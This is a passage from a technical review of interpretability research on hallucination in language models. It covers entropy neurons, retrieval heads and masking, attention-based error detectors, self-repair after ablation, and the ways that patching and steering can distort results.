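The changes that did occur probably came from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. Llama and Mistral add nothing to the logits after the normalization, so rescaling alone can't change their top token. The Llama neurons also lacked the large output weights of the original entropy neurons, so they may not be quite the same kind of neuron.

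### Instruction-tuned models and entropy as a detector

Training a model to follow instructions usually makes it overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are much worse calibrated than base models and traced the problem to the training, not the chat format. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined entropy neurons as a possible explanation. It selected ten in each model and found mostly the same neurons, with similar weights, before and after this training. The paper concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence, but this doesn't follow, because the same neuron may be less active after training, and comparing output weights wouldn't show that.

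Entropy neurons could also affect hallucination detectors that treat high entropy as a warning. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (*INTRYGUE*, 2026) studied six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned, as they answered from supplied documents. The team ran ablations on three of the models. Setting 30 entropy neurons to their average activation consistently lowered entropy, while doing the same to 50 random neurons hardly changed it. Attention heads that copy from the documents helped activate the entropy neurons. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that correct, copied answers can therefore look uncertain and set off false alarms.

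Their remedy reduces the entropy score when the copying heads are active. On long answers to search questions, using the highest entropy in the answer gave an AUROC of 0.65 in Llama 2 7B and 0.62 in Llama 2 13B, and the remedy raised these to 0.72 and 0.73. On short conversational answers, the remedy's AUROC was within 0.01 of that of average entropy in five of the six models. The gains don't show that entropy neurons caused the false alarms, because the activity of copying heads could be informative for other reasons. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and see whether entropy then detects errors better.

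### When a change in confidence changes the error rate

Whether an entropy neuron affects hallucination depends on how a system turns probabilities into text. Under greedy decoding, the model always writes the most likely token. A neuron in the last layer can influence later tokens only through the token the model writes now, because no further layer reads its output. If it only rescales the logits, the whole answer therefore stays the same. (GPT-2 adds a fixed bias after the division, which could reverse a very close ranking.)

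Many systems instead sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, or withhold answers when confidence is low. For the three-token example, the next table gives the chance of a false date under these rules, before and after halving the logits. It covers Wilson Brown and a real player born in 1987 whose question produces the same logits.

| Rule | Invented player | Real player born in 1987 |
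|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Sampling | 98% → 91% | 12% → 24% |
| Most likely token, if its probability is at least 80% | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

With sampling, the same loss of confidence makes hallucination slightly rarer for the invented player but twice as common for the real one. With the threshold, it prevents the model from giving either the false date or the correct one. Lowering confidence, like steering toward abstention, helps only if it affects wrong answers more than correct ones, and the loss measurements on web text don't establish that.

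Rescaling can also change how researchers classify an error. Sadeghi and Becker count an error as confident if at least four out of five samples match. By that rule, "1987" would be a confident error 87% of the time with the original logits but only 46% with the halved ones, even though halving the logits adds no information about Wilson Brown. All these figures come from an invented example. Stolfo and colleagues left question answering to future work, so it remains unknown how much entropy neurons change the rate of hallucination in sampled answers.

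## Attention heads that copy from the context

The copying heads that Kuleshova and colleagues linked to entropy neurons matter more directly for contextual hallucination, because a model that fails to copy the right words from a document into its answer can hardly be faithful to it. Disabling such heads makes models hallucinate. It is less clear whether these heads fail when an unedited model contradicts its documents.

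### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used the needle-in-a-haystack test to look for copying. They hid a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that could be answered only from the needle. One needle was a tip for visitors to San Francisco, which recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park above anything else.

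A head counts as copying a token if the token it attends to most is part of the needle and is also the token the model is writing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, the head's retrieval score is

$$\frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

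In tests of models from four families, only about 3 to 6% of attention heads qualified as copying heads, and 45 to 73% had a copying score of zero. In a version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads copied only certain words or only in certain contexts. Each head's score was similar across models derived from the same base, with correlations above 0.8.

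The score measures only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it can miss heads that retrieve information for a paraphrase or an inference. The paper also cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that heads selected for copying generalize poorly across domains.

Retrieval scores are also hard to use for explaining errors, because a head gets credit only when the model writes a token from the needle. If the model writes something else, every head scores zero at that point, even one that attends to the right token. A low retrieval score on a wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the head failed.

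### Masking retrieval heads and random heads

Wu and colleagues then masked the retrieval heads. When they masked 50, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50% on new needle tests. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. As they masked more retrieval heads, the models first left out details, such as the park, and then gave invented answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

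The researchers also asked Mistral 7B Instruct questions about recent news articles, so that it couldn't answer from memory. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while masking random heads had no significant effect. On knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, masking retrieval heads had little effect when the model answered immediately, but substantially lowered performance when it reasoned step by step (chain-of-thought), presumably because each step refers back to the question and earlier steps.

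*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The altered passages in the table replace the real answer with another, so a model that answers from memory is marked wrong. The last column is an automatic score for whether summaries agree with the facts.

| Heads masked | Altered passages | Ordinary passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 69.7 | 47.6 |
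| 10 retrieval heads | 42.9 | 64.3 | 36.6 |
| 10 random heads | 61.4 | 69.5 | 44.5 |
| 50 retrieval heads | 44.8 | 62.5 | 26.0 |
| 50 random heads | 57.2 | 68.6 | 32.3 |

Masking ten retrieval heads, about 1% of the model's heads, causes nearly all the damage on altered passages. The evidence from summaries is weaker because masking 50 random heads also lowered the summary score a lot. The result varied by about 15 points between random sets, more than the gap between random and retrieval heads.

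The effect also appears in large models. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) masked 100 retrieval heads in the chat versions of Llama 2. Faithfulness fell from 80 to 36 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 86 to 51 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Masking 100 non-retrieval heads instead gave scores of 77 and 88.

Work from 2026 extends the result to other model families and tasks. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Gemma model on counting items in long texts. Masking the 32 top-ranked heads in Qwen turned 67.5% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 8.8% for random heads from the same layers. When six heads were masked in Gemma, the corresponding figures were 33.3% and 12.5%. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) cites Chiang and Yogatama (2025),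 who narrowed the effect to part of each head in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2. Masking the dimensions that change slowly with a token's position badly damaged answers about long documents, while masking those that change quickly did not.

However, retrieval is less concentrated in some newer models. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) studied Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They halved the threshold to 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo 3, and concluded that the unmasked heads in these models partly compensate for the masked ones.

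They then trained each model to prefer its normal responses to those of a copy with its retrieval heads masked. On a long-context benchmark with inputs of 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama 3.1's score from 46.4 to 48.7. Training against a copy with random non-retrieval heads masked raised it to 47.2, so about a third of the gain didn't require masking retrieval heads. At the same length, Qwen3 scored slightly higher when trained against a copy with randomly chosen heads masked (45.9) than against one with retrieval heads masked (45.6). The case for localization is therefore stronger in Llama than in Qwen3.

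### From faithful answers to errors

Masking shows that models use retrieval heads when they answer faithfully, but it doesn't establish Wu and colleagues' broader claim that the heads' activation explains whether a model is faithful or hallucinates. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions faithfully, and masking turns all 80 answers into errors. The 20 original errors could still have causes unrelated to the heads, such as the model misreading the question or a later layer favouring a remembered answer.

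To attribute ordinary errors to these heads, researchers would need two further results:

1. The heads are less active on the model's own errors than on comparable correct answers, by a measure that doesn't depend on what the model writes.
2. Giving the heads the activity they have in a correct answer corrects the errors, and does so more often than the same edit to random heads.

*Improving Contextual Faithfulness* compared the kinds of error caused by masking heads with those in 50 unfaithful answers that Llama 2 7B gave without any edit. This comparison is not enough to show that heads also failed in the unedited answers, because a missing detail looks the same whether a head failed to find it or a later layer discarded it.

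### Steering away from a masked copy

DeCoRe is a method for reducing hallucination that assumes a model with masked retrieval heads makes the kind of mistake the full model should avoid. At each step, both versions predict the next token $x$, and the method combines their probabilities:

$$p(x) \propto \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)^{1+\alpha}}{p_{\text{masked}}(x)^{\alpha}}.$$

The contrast raises the probability of tokens that masking makes less likely. In the main version, its strength $\alpha$ is the entropy of the full model's prediction, so the contrast is stronger when that prediction is more uncertain.

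Take the earlier basketball question, where the model remembers Arkansas but the passage names Duke. With these invented probabilities, the full model's entropy is about 0.94, so $\alpha = 1$ is close to what the method would use:

| Token | Full model | Masked copy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Duke" | 40% | 10% | 79.5% |
| "Arkansas" | 50% | 80% | 15.5% |
| Another token | 10% | 10% | 5.0% |

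DeCoRe raised accuracy on altered passages from 60.6% to 66.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 76.1% to 79.8% in Llama 3 70B. On ordinary passages, it raised accuracy by 1.0 and 1.6 points. On three tests of factual recall without a passage, accuracy changed by less than half a point in either model, which suggests that retrieval heads contribute little to most factual hallucinations.

DeCoRe corrects errors that the full model would have made, so it comes closer than masking to the second result on the list. But it does this by amplifying the heads' effect on the output beyond its normal level. The correction is evidence that the heads can control the output. It would occur whether the heads had been unusually weak or the remembered answer unusually strong, so it doesn't show which of these caused the error.

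Retrieval heads may not be the best way to get this effect. Context-aware decoding, which contrasts a model's predictions with and without the passage, reached 74.2% and 84.7% on the altered passages. Results on MemoTrap, which tests whether a model follows an instruction instead of completing a memorized phrase, are also hard to reconcile with DeCoRe's assumption. Masking 40 to 70 retrieval heads slightly improved Llama 3 8B's accuracy on this test, yet DeCoRe raised that accuracy from 65.9% to 74.1%. This gain may therefore not come from steering away from a copy that makes more of these mistakes.

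### Detecting errors from attention ratios

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use attention to detect contextual hallucinations without claiming that it causes them. For each head, they calculate the average attention weight on a token of the context, $A_{\text{context}}$, and on a token of the answer so far, $A_{\text{new}}$. The lookback ratio is

$$\frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}.$$

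They averaged the ratios over a span of text and fitted a linear probe to all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4o labelled the hallucinated spans, and its judgments agreed with human ones on 97% of a small sample. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of a probe on the residual stream at layer 28:

| Trained on | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.912 | 0.914 |
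| Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.847 |

These results use spans already marked as hallucinated or correct, which a detector wouldn't have in practice. With eight-token windows, the lookback probe's AUROC on the other task fell to 0.66, still above the residual stream probe's 0.58 to 0.59. The lookback probe also transferred to the 13-billion-parameter model after a linear regression matched the two models' heads. Its AUROC across tasks on that model was 0.735 to 0.782, compared with about 0.84 for a probe trained on the larger model.

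The ratio depends on the lengths of the document and the answer as well as on attention. Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on a 1,000-token document and 40% on the answer so far. The ratio is about 0.03 when the answer has 20 tokens and 0.23 when it has 200, although the attention split is the same. If errors are more common at certain points in an answer, the probe could learn that pattern instead of detecting a failure to use the document.

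Chuang and colleagues also used the probe to guide generation. They sampled eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, kept the one with the best probe score, and repeated this until the answer was complete. The share of correct news summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. The method selects among continuations the model has already produced and never edits the heads, so it would work equally well if low attention to the context merely accompanied errors. It therefore isn't a causal test of attention. *LEMON* (2026), a newer method for monitoring models through their attention maps, likewise describes the ratio as predictive of contextual hallucination.

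### Two scores for retrieval-augmented generation

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) do make a causal claim in *ReDeEP*, their study of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In their account, the model hallucinates when it loses the information its copying heads took from the documents, or when MLP blocks in later layers add too much stored knowledge. They call these blocks knowledge FFNs (feed-forward networks).

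Wu and colleagues select retrieval heads by their behavior on the needle test, while Sun and colleagues select copying heads from the weights, by whether attending to a token tends to raise that token's logit. A copying head is therefore not necessarily a retrieval head.

The external context score measures how closely the answer matches the text that a head attends to. For each head, the method averages the final-layer vectors of the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention. The score is the cosine similarity between this average and the current token's final-layer vector. The parametric knowledge score measures how much an MLP block changes the model's prediction. The method applies the output matrix to the residual stream before and after the block, then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two resulting sets of token probabilities.

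ReDeEP's hallucination score adds the knowledge scores of selected blocks and subtracts the context scores of selected heads, with a fitted weight on each part. For each model and dataset, the table compares the AUROC of the better of ReDeEP's two versions with that of the best competing method. RAGTruth contains human-labelled hallucinations, and Dolly is a smaller test with accurate documents.

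| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, best other | Dolly, ReDeEP | Dolly, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.746 | 0.729 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.752 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The scores are useful for detection, but they don't identify copying heads as the source of errors. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. The gap was generally larger for heads with a stronger tendency to copy, but the correlation was only moderate (0.41). The context score also uses the model's final layer, so it can fall when the answer departs from the document for any reason.

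To test causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five knowledge FFNs by ten. Both edits disrupted the model's predictions of truthful responses more than the same edits to nearby heads or blocks did. The experiment included no hallucinated responses, so, like masking, it tests only what the model relies on to produce truthful answers. A tenfold increase is also too large to show the effect of ordinary variation in the FFNs' output.

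They then tried to correct the models' errors by amplifying the copying heads and weakening the knowledge FFNs whenever ReDeEP's score passed a threshold during generation. In GPT-4o's evaluation, the edited models hallucinated somewhat less than the unedited ones. But the method makes both changes at once, so the improvement could come from weakening the FFNs alone.

### Whether the heads fail in ordinary errors

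Wu and colleagues examined retrieval heads in unmasked models that failed the needle test. When a model invented an answer, the heads attended mostly to the first token of the text, which is where attention often goes when a head has nothing to retrieve. When a model gave an irrelevant answer from the text, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part. The first pattern fits the idea that the heads failed. But they don't report how common each pattern was, and a head might also become idle because the model had already started a sentence with no match in the text.

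Sun and colleagues measured how often Llama 2 7B attended to the relevant text when it hallucinated on RAGTruth. They split each document into spans and found the one that received the most attention during the hallucination. GPT-4o then judged whether that span contained the information that the answer contradicted. The span did in 77.5% of cases, which is evidence against misdirected attention as the main cause of contextual errors. The evidence would be stronger with a matching figure for truthful responses. The heads could also still contribute to these errors, since a head can attend to the right words but add too little to the residual stream.

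*Attention Deficits in Language Models* found that the right value could still be decoded on trials the model got wrong. It also tested restating that value near the question, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 in one long-distance test. The model could evidently use the value once it was close by. However, restating the value changed the prompt but not the heads, so the original errors could have come from weak retrieval over a long distance or from a later failure to select the right value.

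Copying heads can also work normally and copy the wrong thing. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested this on sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". In the known circuit for this task, "name mover" heads copy a name from the sentence, and earlier heads steer them away from the repeated name, "Tom". The paper examined 137 of the model's own errors. Patching in the earlier heads' contribution to the name movers' queries reproduced 120 of them, and patching in the other direction restored the right name in 107. In most of these cases, then, the name movers copied a name, but the earlier heads had directed them to the wrong one. This is unusually direct evidence about natural errors because the edits worked in both directions, but it covers only one simple task and only errors that an expanded version of the circuit could reproduce.

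Strengthening the evidence can correct some errors on factual questions too. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) amplified the contribution of the relevant part of the prompt at points where the model had chosen wrongly. Doubling this contribution corrected 43.7% of the failed factual decisions, but failures to follow a rule remained even at 16 times the normal strength. The method also affected real hallucinations from RAGTruth, though whether it reversed them depended on how far the correct token trailed the one the model chose.

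These corrections don't show why the right token had the lower logit. Suppose the document adds 2 to the logit of "Duke" and the model's memory adds 3 to the logit of "Arkansas". Doubling the document's contribution puts "Duke" ahead by 1, whether the 2 was unusually low for this model or the 2 was normal and the 3 was unusually high.

Copying natural head outputs from one run to another avoids this problem. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) did this for models that answer questions about images, using prompts whose text conflicted with the image. It copied each head's output from a run without the conflict into the run with it, then measured the change in the model's preference for the hallucinated answer over the factual one. Some heads promoted the hallucination and others suppressed it. This is close to the second result on the list,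 but it measures a shift in preference instead of counting corrected answers. It also suggests that an error can come from heads that push toward the wrong answer, as well as from heads that do too little. The same experiment on retrieval heads and supplied documents would be a much better test than masking.

Strong copying can produce errors when the context is false. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared five Pythia models with attention-free Mamba models matched for size and training data. The Mamba models failed just as often at recalling facts, but they were less likely to adopt misleading information from the prompt. The models differ in more than attention, so this comparison provides weaker evidence than editing a single model would. If a document gives the wrong date, a head that copies it accurately contributes to a factual hallucination. A detector that looks for weak attention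 to the context would probably miss this error.

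## How self-repair and unnatural activations distort ablation results

Masking a few retrieval heads damaged models' answers, but many of the other ablations and swaps described so far changed almost nothing. Later components sometimes change their own output to compensate for an edit, which researchers call self-repair. So if copying an activation leaves the output unchanged, that activation may still contain the relevant information. The usual interpretation, which *PatchLens* (2026) gives in adapting interpretability methods for non-experts, is that the information is somewhere else. An edit can also make a feature appear to do something it doesn't normally do, by putting the model into a state it never reaches by itself.

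### Direct and total effect

A component's direct effect on a token is the amount that its output adds to that token's logit, with every other component and the divisor in the final normalization held constant. Its total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let everything after it respond. (In the mediation analysis described earlier, the component came between a change in the prompt and the output. Here the component itself is the cause.)

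We might expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also deprive later components of information. But in this invented example, a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token, and removing it costs only 0.6:

| Step | Correct token's logit |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.9 |
| Head removed, everything else frozen | 13.9 |
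| A later head adds 0.6 more than before | 14.5 |
| A later MLP subtracts 0.5 less than before | 15.0 |
| The final normalization enlarges the result by 2% | 15.3 |

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Here the logit changes by −0.6 and the direct effect by −2.0, so self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, or 70% of the head's direct effect. A researcher who measured only the total effect would put the head's contribution at 0.6, which is 30% of its direct effect.

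The MLP's response may not be repair in the ordinary sense, though. Suppose this MLP always subtracts a quarter of whatever the head adds. It then cancels 0.5 of the head's contribution even in the unedited model, and removing the head also removes that cancellation. Rushing and Nanda include this in self-repair under the name "anti-erasure", but no component has taken over the head's function. For this part of the gap, the total effect is the better measure because the direct effect overstates what the head contributes. The later head's extra 0.6 would be repair in the ordinary sense if it appears only after the edit.

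### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found self-repair while tracing how GPT-2 Small does the task with Ann and Tom from the previous section. Normally, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. When they ablated all three name mover heads at once, this difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that directly affected the output. They called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these closely resembled name movers, and two copied both names equally. Rushing and Nanda point out that backup heads also move names in more general text without any ablation, so they do more than replace ablated heads.

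In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a larger model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured the logit of the token the model had originally ranked highest. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect exceeded the total effect. At middle layers, changes in later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation across prompts in how much later layers compensated.

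Later attention layers produced part of the compensation by increasing their contribution. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top token, produced the rest by lowering it less. The MLPs' share grew with depth and was almost all of the compensation by layer 23. Some of this may be ordinary cancellation, as in the invented example, so the 70% doesn't measure how much of a layer's job other layers can do. Early layers had direct effects close to zero, but ablating them had large total effects because they work mainly through the layers that follow.

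### Removing one head at a time

Ablating a whole attention layer is a drastic edit, so Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of single heads with their output on unrelated text. They tested models that included GPT-2, Llama 7B and three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model family they tested, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was incomplete on average.

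Self-repair varies widely around the averages. Later components could restore almost none of a head's contribution on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia 410M often had a substantial direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relation to how much worse the model did without it. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

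Self-repair occurred even for heads with no attention or MLP layer after them, because of the final normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so every remaining contribution grows, the reverse of what an entropy neuron does. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, $z$ is the original logit and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

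$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

With $z = 15.9$, $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = -2.0$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit falls by about 1.7 instead of 2.0. A small change in the divisor matters because it applies to the whole logit. The GPT-2 models that Baroni and colleagues retrained with fixed divisors couldn't compensate in this way.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization contributes about 30%, but they describe this both as a share of the self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect. For the head in the invented example, 30% of the self-repair would be 0.42 logits, while 30% of the direct effect would be 0.60. They treat the figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap each token's value between 0 and 100% to get a usable average.

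A few neurons in the last MLP also made a large difference to self-repair, often by cancelling less of what earlier components had written. Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons in that layer, but for one head, the neuron that compensated most made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where the last MLP compensated most. Rushing and Nanda give no overall figure for the neurons' share of self-repair, because slight changes to the experiment could alter it. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out.

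### Function or by-product

Self-repair is odd because it makes a model robust to ablations it will never experience in use. Wang and colleagues suspected that it comes from dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. But Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla 7B without dropout and the model still repairs itself, so dropout isn't necessary, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can compensate.

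Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but they became more doubtful when they found that normalization contributes to it just by dividing by a smaller number. They warn that other cases may be side effects too. They also discuss the hypothesis that each layer reduces whatever error the earlier layers have left. Suppose several heads can copy a name, and the earliest one to do so also removes the signal that the sentence needs a name. Ablating that head leaves the signal in place, so a later head copies the name instead. In support of this hypothesis, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium whose direct effect shrank when they added its own output to its input. However, they observed informally that heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences didn't seem to benefit from self-repair.

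*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream in unablated models, using about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine between adjacent contributions averaged about −0.2, which means that each layer partly reverses the one before. The pattern was absent 5% of the way through OLMo 7B's training and had begun to appear by 21%. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the network.

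This makes the by-product explanation more plausible. A layer that routinely removes part of what the previous layer wrote will have less to remove after an ablation, which will look like repair. But this correction can't be the whole explanation, because Patrawala and colleagues didn't find it in GPT-2, where both earlier studies found self-repair. They also caution that the response to complete removal may come from a separate mechanism.

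They suggest that the same correction could explain why steering often needs extreme strengths, since the next layer may cancel much of a small push, but they didn't test this. Even if they are right, that wouldn't show that Gemma's entity latents have a large hidden role in abstention. The next layer would presumably also cancel part of a latent's contribution when an unknown name activates it naturally, so the small effect that Che and Li measured at natural values would still be a fair estimate of what the latent contributes in ordinary use.

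### Choosing what replaces a component

The size of an ablation's effect also depends on the value that replaces the component's output. In another invented example, a component outputs 4, 5, 5 and 10 on four inputs. The model's error is zero with these outputs and grows by 1 for each unit of difference between an original output and its replacement.

| Replacement | Value | Average error |
|---|---|---|
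| Zero | 0 | 6.0 |
| Output on another of the four inputs | 4, 5 or 10 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 6 | 2.0 |
| Optimal constant | 5 | 1.5 |

Setting the component to zero makes it look four times as important as setting it to the optimal constant. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss, so that the result excludes any harm that a better constant would avoid. They report that their method finds smaller circuits with lower loss than previous ablation methods. However, the definition doesn't limit the constant to the component's natural range. The search might find an unusual value that happens to help later components, which would make the ablation understate the component's role.

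Zero ablation can understate a component's importance as well as exaggerate it. Rushing and Nanda compared replacing a head's output with zero, its mean or a resampled output in the last layer of Pythia 160M, where only the normalization can compensate. Setting the head to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect had been positive. For another head in that layer, ablation reduced the normalization's divisor on 100% of the tokens where the head mattered most when they used zero, 98.75% with the mean and 90.66% with resampled outputs. An unnatural replacement can therefore increase self-repair and hide a component's role.

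A mean also depends on the dataset used to compute it. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names instead of the original sentences. Every original sentence repeats a name, so an average over them would have preserved the information about repetition that the ablation had to remove. Similarly, for questions like the one about Wilson Brown, replacing a head's output with its average over questions about unknown people would preserve whatever distinguishes unknown names from known ones.

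### A direction that matters only when someone patches it

Copying a natural value from one input to another can still produce an unnatural result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can make an irrelevant direction look important. This can happen when the patched direction lies halfway between a disconnected direction, which varies between the two inputs but doesn't affect any later component, and a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value on both inputs. The patched direction varies because of its disconnected part and affects the output because of its dormant part.

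Their toy network copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Here, $h_1$ is disconnected, $h_2$ is dormant and only $h_3$ carries the signal. The table shows a run with input 1 that receives values from a run with input 5:

| Value copied from the other run | $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
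| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the halfway direction works as well as patching $h_3$. It does so by setting $h_2$ to 2, a value that $h_2$ never takes in an unedited run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small's circuit for names, which includes a signal for which of the two names comes first. The MLP in layer 8 contributes very little to this circuit. The researchers used optimization to find the direction in its neuron activations that most changed the model's answer when they swapped its value between sentences with opposite name orders. Swapping that direction reduced the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names by 46.7%, whereas swapping the activations of the whole MLP increased it by 8%. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons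 to 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that lies in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

The same method found a direction in the residual stream whose effect was much more robust. Swapping it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to give the wrong name the higher logit on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% in a similar test. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to this illusion, and Che and Li note that their own edits are all in the residual stream. The mechanism could also explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits can rewrite a fact at layers where causal tracing finds little. Such an edit can work through a dormant direction whether or not the layer stores the fact.

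Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network partly supports the objection to the definition. As its creators acknowledge, rotating the axes of its hidden layer makes the halfway direction the one that carries the signal, so the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of axes. In GPT-2, though, such a rotation would have to mix activity from different components. The comparison with the whole MLP also doesn't depend on these labels. If swapping all of the MLP's activity doesn't move the answer toward the other name, the 46.7% can't measure what the MLP normally contributes.

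### Steered states that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, almost surely, no real prompt produces exactly the internal state that steering does. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so it can receive only finitely many prompts, and each gives one vector at a given layer and position. These vectors are isolated points in a continuous space, so adding a steering vector to one of them has zero probability of landing exactly on another. The proof covers random directions and differences of means. A vector could be chosen to match another prompt's state at one token, but the states would then almost surely diverge at the next.

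The researchers also tested three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from unedited activations but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt. The steered states were therefore unnatural, but closer to the original prompt than to the alternatives the algorithm tried.

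An exact match is a very strict standard. A steering vector a millionth as long would also produce a state that no prompt reaches, yet it would hardly affect the output. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish harmless edits from those that make later components respond abnormally, and Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to natural ones. Their result does mean that when steering makes a model fabricate, we can't infer that some prompt would produce the same internal state, although a prompt might cause fabrication through a different state.

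### Checking null and positive results

| Distortion | Null result | Positive result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | May hide a real role | Probably understates the role | Ablate likely backups too, or freeze them |
| Unnatural replacement value | May hide a role by increasing self-repair | May reflect general damage | Compare several replacement values |
| Dormant direction | Little affected | May credit the wrong component | Patch the whole component |
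| Steering beyond the natural range | Little affected | Shows control but not use | Repeat at natural values |

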